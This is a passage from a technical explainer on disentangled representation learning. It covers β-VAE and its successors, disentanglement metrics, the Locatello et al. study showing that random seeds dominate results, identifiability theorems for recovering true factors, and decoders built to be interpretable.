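With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues generally needed a larger β to separate the factors, and they give two reasons why it might help. A larger β pulls the code more strongly towards the prior, whose coordinates are independent, and so favours independent coordinates in the code. It also limits how much information the code can carry, so the code has to be efficient. If the data came from a few independent causes, the most efficient description may be a list of those causes.

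Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) give a more detailed account in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. Under a heavy penalty, the encoder's distributions for different pictures are broad and overlap, so the decoder often receives a code that could just as well have come from another picture. The resulting reconstruction error is smallest when the two pictures look alike, so training tends to give similar pictures nearby codes. In one test, the pictures differed only in the horizontal and vertical position of a blurred dot. With β = 1, the network spread the position over four coordinates, and small steps in the code sometimes made the dot jump. With β = 150, it used two coordinates and the dot moved smoothly.

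Rotating a code doesn't change which pictures are neighbours, so overlap doesn't determine the axes. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the axes come from differences in how much each factor improves the copy. To see these differences, they gave a simplified network the true factors behind the dSprites pictures of simple shapes, and gradually raised how much information it could pass to the decoder. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the copies showed only the shape's position. Its size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. This establishes an order of importance, but it doesn't show whether an encoder would separate the factors, because the network received them already separated.

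The heavier penalty makes the copies worse. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain why by splitting the KL term, averaged over the data, into two parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set, and I(x; z) is the mutual information between inputs and codes. Penalising the second part encourages independent coordinates, but penalising I(x; z) removes information that the decoder needs. The copies therefore become blurrier, and factors that change only a few pixels, like the warning lamp in the street scenes, may disappear from the code. Higgins and colleagues found that separation is best at intermediate values of β. When β is too high, the code can no longer hold every factor and mixes them again.

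Higgins and colleagues tested their method on all 737,280 dSprites pictures. They took pairs of pictures that shared one factor, such as size, but otherwise differed at random, and averaged the absolute differences between the two codes over many pairs. A linear classifier then predicted the shared factor from these averages. It was right 99.2% of the time for a β-VAE with β = 4, compared with 61.6% for an ordinary VAE and 84.9% for PCA.

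This test was too lenient. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that scored 100% even though its code contained no information about rotation. When the images in each pair shared a size, the size coordinate hardly differed between them, and the same was true of position. When none of these coordinates had a difference near zero, the classifier could infer that the shared factor was rotation.

### Penalising dependence more directly

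Burgess and colleagues try to avoid the blurred copies by relaxing the restriction during training. Their method, now usually known as AnnealedVAE, maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

The large weight γ keeps the KL close to the target C, which starts low and gradually rises during training. The code should therefore capture the most important factors first and add the others as its capacity grows. By the end, it can hold enough information for sharp reconstructions.

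Kim and Mnih's method, FactorVAE, leaves the ordinary KL term alone and adds a penalty on the total correlation:

TC = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_k))

The total correlation measures how far the actual distribution of codes is from the one we would get if each coordinate kept its own distribution but was independent of the others. It is zero if the coordinates are independent. For two jointly Gaussian coordinates with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 for a correlation of 0.9.

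The formula is hard to compute for real codes, so FactorVAE estimates its value by shuffling. It randomly swaps the values of each code coordinate between pictures in a batch, which breaks any dependence between coordinates. A second network learns to distinguish shuffled codes from real ones. The better it does, the more dependent the coordinates are.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, arrived at nearly the same penalty by splitting the KL term further:

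average KL = I(x; z) + TC + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The last part measures how far each individual coordinate departs from the prior. Their method, β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation by β and estimates it from small batches, without a second network. In their tests, a high β did less damage than in a β-VAE, where β also penalises the information in the code. Removing the penalty on information made no significant difference, which suggests the total correlation is the part worth adjusting.

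DIP-VAE replaces the total correlation with something simpler. Apart from the weights on the two sums, one version adds the penalty

Σ Cov(μᵢ, μⱼ)² + Σ (Var(μᵢ) − 1)²

where the first sum runs over pairs of different coordinates. It pushes the encoder's means μ towards zero covariance and a variance of 1. The other version, DIP-VAE-II, does the same with the noisy codes that the decoder receives.

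A low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement, as Kim and Mnih point out, because a code that ignores its input has a total correlation of zero. Even an informative code can have independent coordinates that each mix several factors, as in the twisted normal distribution. Independence therefore doesn't explain why the coordinates of a trained VAE often line up with recognisable factors.

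### Why VAEs prefer some axes

Rolínek and colleagues found an explanation in a simplification used in most VAE encoders. A bell curve in several dimensions can be tilted, so that the noise in one coordinate is correlated with the noise in another. The usual encoder can't tilt its noise because it outputs only a separate standard deviation σ for each coordinate, which makes its covariance matrix diagonal. Rotating the code wouldn't affect the loss if the encoder could tilt its noise, but with this restriction some rotations have a lower loss than others.

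They illustrate this with a decoder that turns two coordinates into three outputs:

(4z₁ + z₂, −3z₁ + z₂, 5z₁ − z₂)

Noise in the code adds an average squared error of

(4² + 3² + 5²)σ₁² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σ₂² = 50σ₁² + 3σ₂²

For precise codes, the KL term depends on the noise mainly through log σ₁ + log σ₂, so a given KL fixes the product σ₁σ₂. If this product is 1, the lowest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. The encoder reaches it by adding little noise to z₁, which has a large effect on the output, and a lot to z₂.

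Now suppose the encoder rotates the code by 45 degrees and the decoder rotates it back. The error becomes 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂², and its lowest value is about 52.4. The rotated code contains the same information, but both coordinates now have large effects, so noise in either one adds substantial error.

Turning the original axes by about five degrees lowers the error to 23.2, the minimum for any rotation. At that angle, the two coordinates change the output in perpendicular directions. If we draw these changes as two arrows, the lowest error possible at each angle is proportional to the product of the arrows' lengths. Rotating the code changes the arrows but not the area of the parallelogram they span, and for a given area the product is smallest when the arrows are perpendicular.

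With a curved decoder, the same argument applies to small changes around each code. Rolínek and colleagues prove that in the best arrangement, the coordinates have perpendicular effects everywhere, if each coordinate is either precise or collapsed. This condition held for most of the training in their experiments. Although nobody designed it to, the VAE therefore does something like PCA near each input.

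To test this, they gave a β-VAE an encoder that could tilt its noise. On dSprites, this model's average score was 0.12, where 1 means perfect separation. The usual β-VAE averaged 0.33, an ordinary VAE 0.21 and a plain autoencoder 0.09. The decoder's effects were also much further from perpendicular when the noise could tilt. Even the best score is low, so the preference for perpendicular axes is far from enough to separate all the factors.

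Perpendicular axes match the true factors if each factor changes the output at right angles to the others and by a different amount. If two factors change the output by the same amount, other perpendicular axes fit equally well. For example, moving a round dot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular ways but equally strongly, so the axes could instead be two diagonal movements.

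Factors whose effects overlap cause a more serious problem. Suppose raising a reactor's temperature increases two by-products equally, while an impurity increases only the first. The effects of temperature and impurity on the two measurements are then (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 45 degrees apart. If a VAE uses perpendicular axes, at least one of its coordinates must mix temperature and impurity.

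*Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin, 2019) demonstrates this with an artificial problem that has three true components. With β = 1, the learned components were closer to perpendicular than the true ones. With β = 5, one component vanished and the other two became perpendicular, even though training had started from the correct answer. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the data had two separate causes.

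Stühmer and colleagues prefer to fix the axes by using a prior that changes when rotated. But the shape of the prior then determines which axes the network finds. In dSprites, for example, where the shapes are spread evenly over a square, a fairly flat prior favours horizontal and vertical coordinates, whereas a sharply peaked one favours the two diagonals. The designer would need a reason to think that one of these priors suits the data.

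### Two ways to score a code

Researchers usually measure disentanglement on data whose true factors they know. Chen and colleagues proposed the Mutual Information Gap (MIG). For each factor v, it takes the two coordinates with the most mutual information about v and computes

[I(z_first; v) − I(z_second; v)] / H(v)

H(v) is the entropy of the factor, which is the most information any coordinate could have about it. The MIG is the average of this gap over all factors. It is high if each factor has one coordinate that is far more informative than the rest.

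DCI disentanglement starts from a table of how important each coordinate is for predicting each factor. For every coordinate j, it converts the importances into shares that add up to 1 and computes their entropy Hⱼ, scaled so that an even split over all factors gives 1. The score is

Σⱼ ρⱼ(1 − Hⱼ)

where ρⱼ is the coordinate's share of all the importance in the table. It is high if each useful coordinate serves only one factor.

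Here are two invented codes for photographs that vary in camera angle and brightness. Each entry is the mutual information divided by the factor's entropy.

| | Code A: z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Code B: z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In code A, the gap is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 for the angle and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for the brightness, so the MIG is 0.5. In code B, both gaps are 0.8, so the MIG is 0.8. If we use the same entries as importances, DCI disentanglement reverses the order. Each coordinate in code A is important for only one factor, so its score is 1. The only useful coordinate in code B is equally important for both factors, so its score is 0.

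Most people would find code A easier to read. Its angle may take up two coordinates for a good reason, as the floor hues did. In code B, every change to z₁ could alter both angle and brightness. The MIG measures whether several coordinates share a factor, so it doesn't penalize code B for combining two factors in one coordinate.

The metrics also disagree in practice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) compares two networks trained on the 3D-Shapes pictures of coloured rooms. Their latent traversals look about equally well separated, with the second network's perhaps slightly better. The first network has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second has the higher DCI score (0.94 against 0.77), so a paper that reported only one of these scores could rank either network first.

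### The 12,000-model experiment

Each new method came with tests in which it did better than earlier ones. In a 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues reimplemented six methods (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE) and compared them under the same conditions. They trained each method on seven data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance elements of training. All 12,600 resulting networks had the same layers and a code of ten numbers.

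No method was consistently the best. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor setting scored better than an unlucky run with a good one. A network shown in a paper with clearly separated coordinates may therefore be the result of a lucky run.

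Researchers exploring new data can't use the scores to identify the good runs, because the scores require the true factors, which they don't have. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities available without labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, could replace the scores. They found some correlations but no reliable pattern.

They also tried choosing the penalty strength and method on one data set with known factors and then using them elsewhere. In each trial, they picked the best setting for one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen network on another seed. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time when the data set and the score stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score changed too. Even with a good setting, a researcher still wouldn't know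 which of its 50 runs to trust.

During training, most of these methods penalise dependence in the noisy codes that the decoder receives, but researchers usually discard the noise afterwards and study the means. As Locatello and colleagues increased the penalty, the total correlation of the noisy codes generally fell, but that of the means often rose. DIP-VAE-I was the main exception, as expected, since it penalises the covariances of the means.

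Noise can hide a strong correlation. Suppose the means of two nearly collapsed coordinates each have a variance of 0.01 and their correlation is 0.9. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each reduces the correlation to about 0.009. The correlation then adds almost nothing to the penalty, but a scientist who plots the means will still see the two coordinates rise and fall together.

Locatello and colleagues also tested a common argument for disentangled codes, that they let other models learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code and divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Classifiers trained on these codes were often more accurate on the dSprites variants, but this pattern was weak or absent on other data, such as pictures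 of cars. The higher accuracy may also simply reflect how much information the code contains, which some of the scores partly measure.

### Replies and harder tests

Locatello and colleagues tested only some of the choices a user might make. They kept the layers and the length of the code fixed, and trained β-TCVAE with batches of 64 pictures, although its inventors had used 2,048. Different choices could have raised some scores, but would not obviously solve the problem of recognising a good run. Nearly all the pictures were synthetic, with a few factors that varied independently, which should have made the task easier than it is with most real data.

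Stühmer and colleagues object that the impossibility proof covers only priors in which every coordinate is independent, whereas their prior allows dependence within groups of coordinates. They report a better balance between separation and reconstruction in 1,280 experiments. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't show that their prior finds the right factors in general. The example of the square suggests that a different prior could lead to different axes on the same data.

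Another reply is to choose settings that give similar codes in repeated runs, which requires no labels. Locatello and colleagues mention a method of this kind as promising. It should help to exclude codes that depend on the random seed. But agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if training favors perpendicular axes, every run could produce the same wrong ones.

Whether disentangled codes help also depends on the task. Predicting a factor, as the probe for reactor temperature did, requires only that the code contain it somewhere. In the 2020 version of their study, Locatello and colleagues cite later work on visual puzzles, where a network has to reason about how several factors change across a series of pictures. Disentangled codes reduced the number of examples the network needed. They also cite work on fairness, in which separating a sensitive attribute helped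 limit its influence on predictions.

The 2020 version adds photographs of a real robot arm. Averaged over seven scores, the choice of method explained about 51% of the variation in these tests, and method and strength together explained about 73%. The seed therefore mattered less than in the original experiment, but it still accounted for about a quarter of the variation. More worryingly, the networks' copies lost the shapes in a version of dSprites that used patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* as backgrounds. A stronger penalty on the code is unlikely to bring back a small object when a busy background accounts for most of the pixel error.

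Real factors are also often correlated, and a penalty on dependence can then discourage the correct code. If age and income have a correlation of 0.5 in a data set, a code with one coordinate for each has a total correlation of about 0.14. FactorVAE would penalise this code, and training could instead produce one whose coordinates are uncorrelated mixtures of age and income. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

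Newer work often gives the network additional information. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026), the network learns from how actions affect a system. The paper also reports results for VAEs trained for comparison on an abstract data set. When these included the effects of actions, the version with a total correlation penalty had a higher average MIG for all but one of the hidden variables, and the paper suggests adding this penalty to its own method. The older penalties can thus still be useful alongside another source of information. The result doesn't contradict the 2019 finding, which concerned networks that receive only unlabelled examples, and results on abstract data are weak evidence of how well the method would work on photographs.

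According to IEEE's *Disentangled representation learning*, an undated overview, the 2019 experiment led much of the field to turn to weak supervision, such as paired examples, and methods with mathematical guarantees. Applied researchers often settle for separating groups of coordinates, such as one group for what someone says and another for their voice. This can be enough to change the voice in a recording, even if no single coordinate in either group has a meaning.

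### Naming a separated coordinate

Even if a method gives every factor its own coordinate, its loss doesn't label the factors, so someone still has to run latent traversals and decide what is changing. Kim and Mnih consider this too subjective and time-consuming for comparing methods, but they note there was no other practical way to judge disentanglement when the true factors are unknown.

Training for disentangled codes sometimes makes them readable. Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on pictures of chairs and found coordinates for the direction a chair faces, its width and the style of its legs. The network could even produce an armchair on the base of a round office chair, a combination missing from its training pictures. On photographs of celebrities, they found coordinates for skin colour and colour saturation, but changing another coordinate gradually turned an elderly man into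 a younger woman. The network may have failed to separate age from sex, or the coordinate may reflect a real pattern in the collection, if the older celebrities in it are mostly men. The images look the same either way, and labelling the coordinate "age" would leave out the change in sex.

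## Under what conditions can the true factors be recovered?

The impossibility theorem covers methods that receive only unlabelled examples and assume nothing about how the factors produced them. With extra information or a restriction on the decoder, researchers can sometimes prove that the factors are identifiable. This means that any two models that meet the assumptions and fit unlimited data perfectly must give the same factors, apart from differences that the proof specifies.

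For single factors, the usual goal is recovery up to reordering and rescaling:

ẑᵢ = ρᵢ(s_π(i))

Here s is the list of true factors, ẑ is the recovered code, π is a reordering, and each ρᵢ is an invertible function of one number. The function may be curved, so the scale can be uneven, as it was for Kramer's angle. Many theorems guarantee less than this. For photographs that vary in camera angle a and brightness b, the main degrees are:

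| Recovery up to | A code that would still be possible | Does one coordinate follow the angle alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Order, sign and units | (−3b, 2a) | Yes |
| Order and uneven rescaling | (b³, a + a³) | Yes, on an uneven scale |
| A linear mixture | (a + b, a − b) | No |
| Any invertible change | (a + b², b + (a + b²)²) | No |

If a mixture of k factors is linear and has no noise, k + 1 well-chosen examples with known factors are enough to undo it. Undoing an arbitrary curved mixture could take any number of examples.

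### Labels that change how the factors vary

The identifiable VAE (iVAE), which Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs a label u for each input, such as the day or the laboratory it came from. The label doesn't have to say what the factors are, but their distribution must depend on it. The iVAE therefore replaces the VAE's fixed prior with one that it learns for each label, and maximises

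E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x, u) ‖ p(z|u))

Under each label, the prior treats the coordinates as independent. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that the proof for the iVAE and those for many related methods start in the same way. Suppose that the true factors c and another model's code c′ both fit the data for every label. Then c = τ(c′) for some invertible function τ, and the two densities are related by

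p′(c′|u) = p(τ(c′)|u) × |det J_τ(c′)|

The last term measures how much τ stretches the space around c′. It is the same for every label, because one decoder produces all the data. If we take logarithms and subtract the equation for a reference label u₀, the term disappears:

log p′(c′|u) − log p′(c′|u₀) = log p(τ(c′)|u) − log p(τ(c′)|u₀)

The rest of the proof determines which functions τ can satisfy this equation. Suppose a reactor's temperature t and impurity n are independent and follow standard normal distributions on weekdays, and that the variance of t rises to 4 on Saturdays. The right-hand side is then ⅜t² − log 2. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, t = (c₁′ + c₂′)/√2, so t² contains the product c₁′c₂′. But if c₁′ and c₂′ are independent under both labels, the left-hand side is a function of c₁′ plus a function of c₂′, with no product term. This rules out the rotated code, whose coordinates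 have a correlation of 0.6 on Saturdays. The rotation could not have been detected from weekday data alone.

One change of this kind rules out the rotation but not every curved mixture. The usual condition for k independent factors is at least 2k + 1 labels that change the factors' distributions in sufficiently different ways. If the labels only shift the averages of normally distributed factors, however, the differences of logarithms are linear in the factors, so enough different shifts force τ to be linear, apart from a constant, but still allow rotations. If no label affects the impurity, the proof doesn't establish how the code represents it.

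Yi and colleagues also ask when a model can predict data for a label missing from its training data. Suppose each label is a combination of drugs drawn from ten, and the logarithm of the factors' density is a sum of effects of single drugs and pairs, plus a constant for each combination. Then data from the 56 conditions with no drug, one drug or two drugs determine what happens under all 1,024 combinations. They prove this but don't test it in experiments, and the result doesn't hold if three drugs have a joint effect that their pairs don't account for.

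### Time and pairs

The order of events can take the place of a label. In 2016, Hyvärinen and Morioka cut a recording into segments and used the segment number as u. A year later they used how each factor depends on its own past. Suppose the reactor's temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with its value an hour earlier, and the impurity has a correlation of 0.1 with its own. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, the first coordinate has a correlation of 0.4 with the second coordinate an hour later. In the unmixed code, this correlation is zero. If both factors had the same correlation with their past values, it would be zero in the rotated code too, and this test could not distinguish the codes.

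Pairs of inputs that differ in only a few factors also help. If someone photographs an object, turns the camera and photographs it again, only the camera angle changes. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, a change of 1 in the camera angle becomes a change of 0.71 in each of two coordinates. A method can look for the code in which the pairs differ in as few coordinates as possible. Johann Brehmer and colleagues proved in 2022 that pairs from before and after an intervention can identify the factors and the causal links between them, even if nobody knows which factor changed. Two factors that always change together would remain mixed.

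### Factors that influence each other

The iVAE assumes that the factors are independent given the label, which is often false when one factor causes another. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that each factor is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise. Its labels are environments, such as different experimental treatments, which can change several causal mechanisms at once.

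Ng and colleagues prove that the full network of causes and effects is identifiable, but that a factor may stay mixed with some of its direct causes. For a pendulum and its shadow, one coordinate can follow the angle alone, while the coordinate for the shadow's position may also contain the angle. Ten factors with no causal links between them would require at least 21 environments, and links increase the number. They tested the theory only in simulations.

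Sometimes one of the factors can itself be measured, such as the angle of a joint in a robot arm. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) use such a factor as the label in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*. Because this factor also affects the picture, the stretching term no longer cancels. They remove the term by requiring the decoder to preserve volume, which they admit is quite strict. They also need to know the causal network in advance, and they recover groups of factors rather than single ones.

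Using more measured factors can make the result worse. For example, a reactor's pressure depends on its temperature and the amount of gas inside. Temperature and the amount of gas may be independent in general, but they become dependent once we know the pressure, because a hotter reactor at the same pressure must contain less gas. Kim and colleagues therefore search for the set of measured factors that splits the remaining ones into the most independent groups.

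### Restrictions on the decoder

Without labels, the assumption has to concern how the factors produce the data. One possibility is that their effects add up:

g(s) = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂)

An additive decoder roughly describes a picture of two objects that don't overlap. If s₁ affects a pixel through s₁², rotating the code generally produces a product of the two new coordinates, which an additive decoder cannot represent. If all the effects were linear, the rotated decoder would still be additive, so proofs of this kind also require the effects to have enough curvature.

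The factors might also be recovered if their influence is sparse, meaning that each measurement depends on only a few of them. The autoencoder is then trained with a penalty on non-zero entries in the decoder's Jacobian, the table of how fast each measurement changes with each code coordinate. Rotating the code tends to make every measurement depend on every coordinate, which raises the penalty. But real measurements may depend on all the factors.

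Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, allow this, provided that the factors affect different measurements in sufficiently different ways. They train an autoencoder to reproduce its input while making

E[log det(JᵀJ)]

as large as possible. The absolute values in each row of J, which belongs to one measurement, may add up to at most a constant C. The determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the columns of J, so it is large when the factors have strong effects in very different directions. Without the limit on the rows, the network could increase the volume for free by shrinking the scale of the code.

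Suppose two factors, s₁ and s₂, produce four measurements: s₁, −s₁, s₂ and −s₂. The rows of J are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which meet the limit for C = 1, and the determinant is 4. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, every entry becomes 0.71 or −0.71, and the absolute values in each row add up to 1.41. To meet the limit, the network has to shrink the entries to 0.5, which lowers the determinant to 1. The original code therefore scores better on the training objective.

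The same argument covers every other code in this example:

1. Another code changes J to JM, where M is the table of how fast the true factors change with the new coordinates. This multiplies the determinant by (det M)².
2. Since J contains the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rows of M are also rows of JM. Their absolute values therefore add up to at most 1, and so their lengths are at most 1.
3. The size of a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of the rows, and equals it only if the rows are perpendicular. So det M can reach 1 or −1 only if each row of M consists of a single 1 or −1 and zeros. Such an M only reorders the coordinates and changes signs.
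4. This is true at every point of the code, and M can't jump from one order to another because it varies continuously. Each coordinate therefore follows the same factor everywhere.

Nguyen and Fu's general proof has the same outline. It requires the rows to spread widely enough within the limit, but doesn't need measurements that respond to only one factor. This condition requires at least twice as many measurements as factors, and is easier to meet with many more. The proof allows the factors to depend on each other. Assuming instead that factors have perpendicular effects, as they tend to in VAEs, has so far only been enough to exclude other codes close to the true one.

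Nguyen and Fu tested the method on simulated data. The scores below are R², the share of a true factor's variance that its matching coordinate can predict, allowing for curves:

| Simulated data | Diverse influence | Sparse influence | Perpendicular effects | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 factors, 60 measurements, linear | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 5 factors, 60 measurements, nonlinear | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
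| 3 factors, 40 measurements, nonlinear | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 factors, 5 measurements, nonlinear | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The last row has too few measurements for the theorem to apply, and the method's advantage disappears. The method does better in the other rows because Nguyen and Fu built the data to nearly meet their condition.

A simulation of gene activity was a fairer test because the condition could not be enforced there. The simulated network, taken from published experiments on mice, had five regulators controlling 178 genes. Each recovered coordinate had an R² of about 1 with one regulator and about 0 with the others, while the plain autoencoder separated none of the regulators.

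### When neurons align with single factors

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask a similar question about classification networks. They assume that the probability of each class depends on weighted sums of the factors. If the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are independent sums that affect these probabilities, then after perfect training, the part of the layer's activity that affects the classification is a linear mixture of the factors. With fewer neurons, the best network generally distorts the factors nonlinearly.

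Getting from a linear mixture to single factors takes further assumptions. In one theorem, there are exactly as many neurons as factors, and neither the factors nor the neurons' outputs can be negative. Among equally accurate networks with the same amount of variation within classes, training picks the one with the lowest average squared activity. A neuron that outputs s₁ + s₂ has a squared activity of

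s₁² + s₂² + 2s₁s₂

The last term is positive on average, and it is absent for a neuron that responds to only one factor. Activity is therefore lowest only when each neuron responds to a single factor. If the factors could be negative, the term could average to zero, and mixing factors in a neuron would then not increase activity.

In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, Zhou and Klindt measured the average correlation between each factor and its matching neuron. Without a penalty on large weights, only 3 of 10 networks reached 0.90 within a million training steps. With a suitable penalty, all 10 did, and the average was 0.99. Giving the factors random signs reduced the average to 0.05. The theorem assumes that the neurons' outputs are never negative, but allowing negative outputs reduced the average only to 0.97, so some of the theorem's conditions may be stronger than necessary.

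A second theorem covers factors that are mostly zero. Even when the network compresses them into fewer numbers, they can be recovered if no two sparse combinations produce the same compressed numbers. Sparse autoencoders are meant for factors compressed in this way. Zhou and Klindt compressed 16 simulated factors into eight numbers and tried to recover them without labels. The average correlation between the recovered and true factors was about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and lower when two or three were.

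The true factors are unknown in real networks, so Zhou and Klindt tested the theory indirectly. It predicts that neurons that are easier to interpret should more often have a close match in another network. This was true for all 12 comparisons between four image models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. The results for image models fit the theory, but they could also arise if easily interpreted neurons just respond to conspicuous features that any network would learn.

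### Can the assumptions be checked?

Some of these conditions can be checked, at least in part. If an iVAE's coordinates are clearly correlated among inputs with the same label, either training has failed or the factors are not independent given the label. It is harder to check that every label shares one decoder. If the labels are two hospitals that use different scanners, a difference between their images may come from the scanners rather than the patients, and the stretching term may not cancel.

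Diverse influence is even harder to check because it is a condition on the true decoder. Examining the learned decoder instead would be circular, because training pushed its rows apart whether or not the true decoder's rows are diverse.

Ng and colleagues write that many assumptions about environments in earlier work "are often violated in real problems". For example, some proofs require experiments that each alter one hidden factor, but a biologist who doesn't know the factors can hardly guarantee this. Zhou and Klindt doubt that anyone could determine, even with unlimited data, whether a true sparse process generated real observations.

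Nguyen and Fu defend such assumptions by arguing that diverse influence is plausible for gene regulation, because regulators activate some genes and repress others. Zhou and Klindt found that moderate violations of several of their conditions did little harm. Ong and colleagues also found that training tended to avoid a mixture that their assumptions allowed.

These successes offer limited reassurance because Ong and colleagues and Nguyen and Fu both chose their training settings using data with known factors, which someone exploring new data doesn't have. A stronger test would be to intervene in the real system. For example, an engineer could heat the reactor while holding everything else fixed and see whether only one coordinate changes. This is possible only for factors that someone can control, but if it worked for several of them, it would lend some support to the rest of the code.

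### Identifiable but not understandable

Identifiability makes a code no longer arbitrary, but it doesn't name the coordinates or necessarily make the encoder easier to follow. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe the missing step as transferring a name from a human concept to a coordinate. In the simplest case, they require the coordinate to depend on a single factor and to stay the same when someone forces the other factors to change. Its average value must also either only rise or only fall as that factor increases.

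They point out that disentanglement alone doesn't ensure this. For example, a coordinate equal to the square of how far a reactor's temperature is from normal depends only on temperature, but it has the same value whether the reactor is too hot or too cold by the same amount. Requiring recovery up to an invertible rescaling rules out this example, but the true factors may still not match the concepts people use.

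Suppose a program draws coloured shapes by choosing the amounts of red, green and blue light independently. A method that recovers the true factors perfectly will return those three amounts. A painter who wants to make a shape paler without changing its hue would have to adjust several together. A code with coordinates for hue, saturation and brightness would suit the painter better, but it would count as entangled in a test based on the true factors.

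## Can the decoder be built so that the code is readable from the start?

Recovering the true factors doesn't name them, but the decoder can be built so that a researcher can work out what a coordinate means from the decoder itself. If each coordinate can affect only a few named measurements, a biologist can interpret it by looking at which genes those measurements belong to. If the code has to follow a short equation, a physicist can interpret the coordinates by recognising the equation's terms.

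*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of imposing such a restriction. Adding a penalty to the loss encourages the restriction but doesn't guarantee it, while building it into the network's architecture guarantees it for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

A restricted decoder is a special case of a free one, so with perfect training it can't copy the training data any better. Vinuesa and colleagues think scientists should sometimes accept a less accurate model if it shows a simple mechanism. Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor design, and they report language models that meet their definition of interpretable and perform as well as opaque ones. Both views may be right. A restriction that is false of the data makes the copies worse or the code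 misleading, but one that is true barely reduces accuracy and may even improve it on new data by preventing overfitting.

### Parts that can only add

An ordinary decoder can draw a 3 by drawing an 8 and subtracting its left side. The coordinate for the 8 then contributes to pictures that contain no 8, which makes it hard to name. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, discourage this by penalising negative weights. Each weight w in the encoder and decoder adds the following to the loss:

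α₁|w| + ½α₂w² if w < 0, and 0 otherwise

The code numbers in this network are always positive, so a coordinate with positive weights can only add ink to the picture. An earlier method used only the squared term, which left many small negative weights because it barely penalises them. The absolute value is meant to remove these, but Ayinde and Zurada smooth it near zero to keep training stable. With their settings, the smoothed term only doubles the push toward zero on weights between −0.1 and 0. Most weights still ended up non-negative.

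On MNIST, the network learned small strokes and dots, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder learned blurred digits or large parts of them. Ayinde and Zurada then used both kinds of encoder in classifiers, for MNIST and for photographs of toys. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly, before and after they trained the whole network further with labels:

| Pictures | Encoder | Before | After |
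|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary sparse | 73.5 | 97.7 |
| Digits | Non-negative | 84.7 | 97.4 |
| Toys | Ordinary sparse | 56.2 | 81.4 |
| Toys | Non-negative | 69.5 | 81.2 |

The final result was therefore 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points worse. The non-negative network copied its training digits better than the ordinary one, but with more than 400 code numbers it did worse than the earlier method.

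A neuron can be readable without standing for a single concept. In a small network trained on news stories, Ayinde and Zurada labelled each first-layer neuron with its ten most strongly weighted words. Stories about company earnings and acquisitions depended mostly on the same neurons, so neither topic had a neuron to itself.

A decoder without negative weights suits data whose causes add something. A shadow removes light, so the decoder can reproduce it only by turning down every coordinate that brightens the shaded area, which leaves no single coordinate that stands for the shadow. A drug that switches genes off would cause the same problem.

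### Coordinates as lists of genes

In scVI, the autoencoder for single-cell data, several nonlinear layers separate the code from the genes. In 2020, Valentine Svensson and colleagues replaced them with a single table of weights. If wᵢⱼ is the weight from coordinate j to gene i, the decoder predicts that gene i's share of the cell's RNA is

ρᵢ = exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / Σₕ exp(Σⱼ wₕⱼzⱼ)

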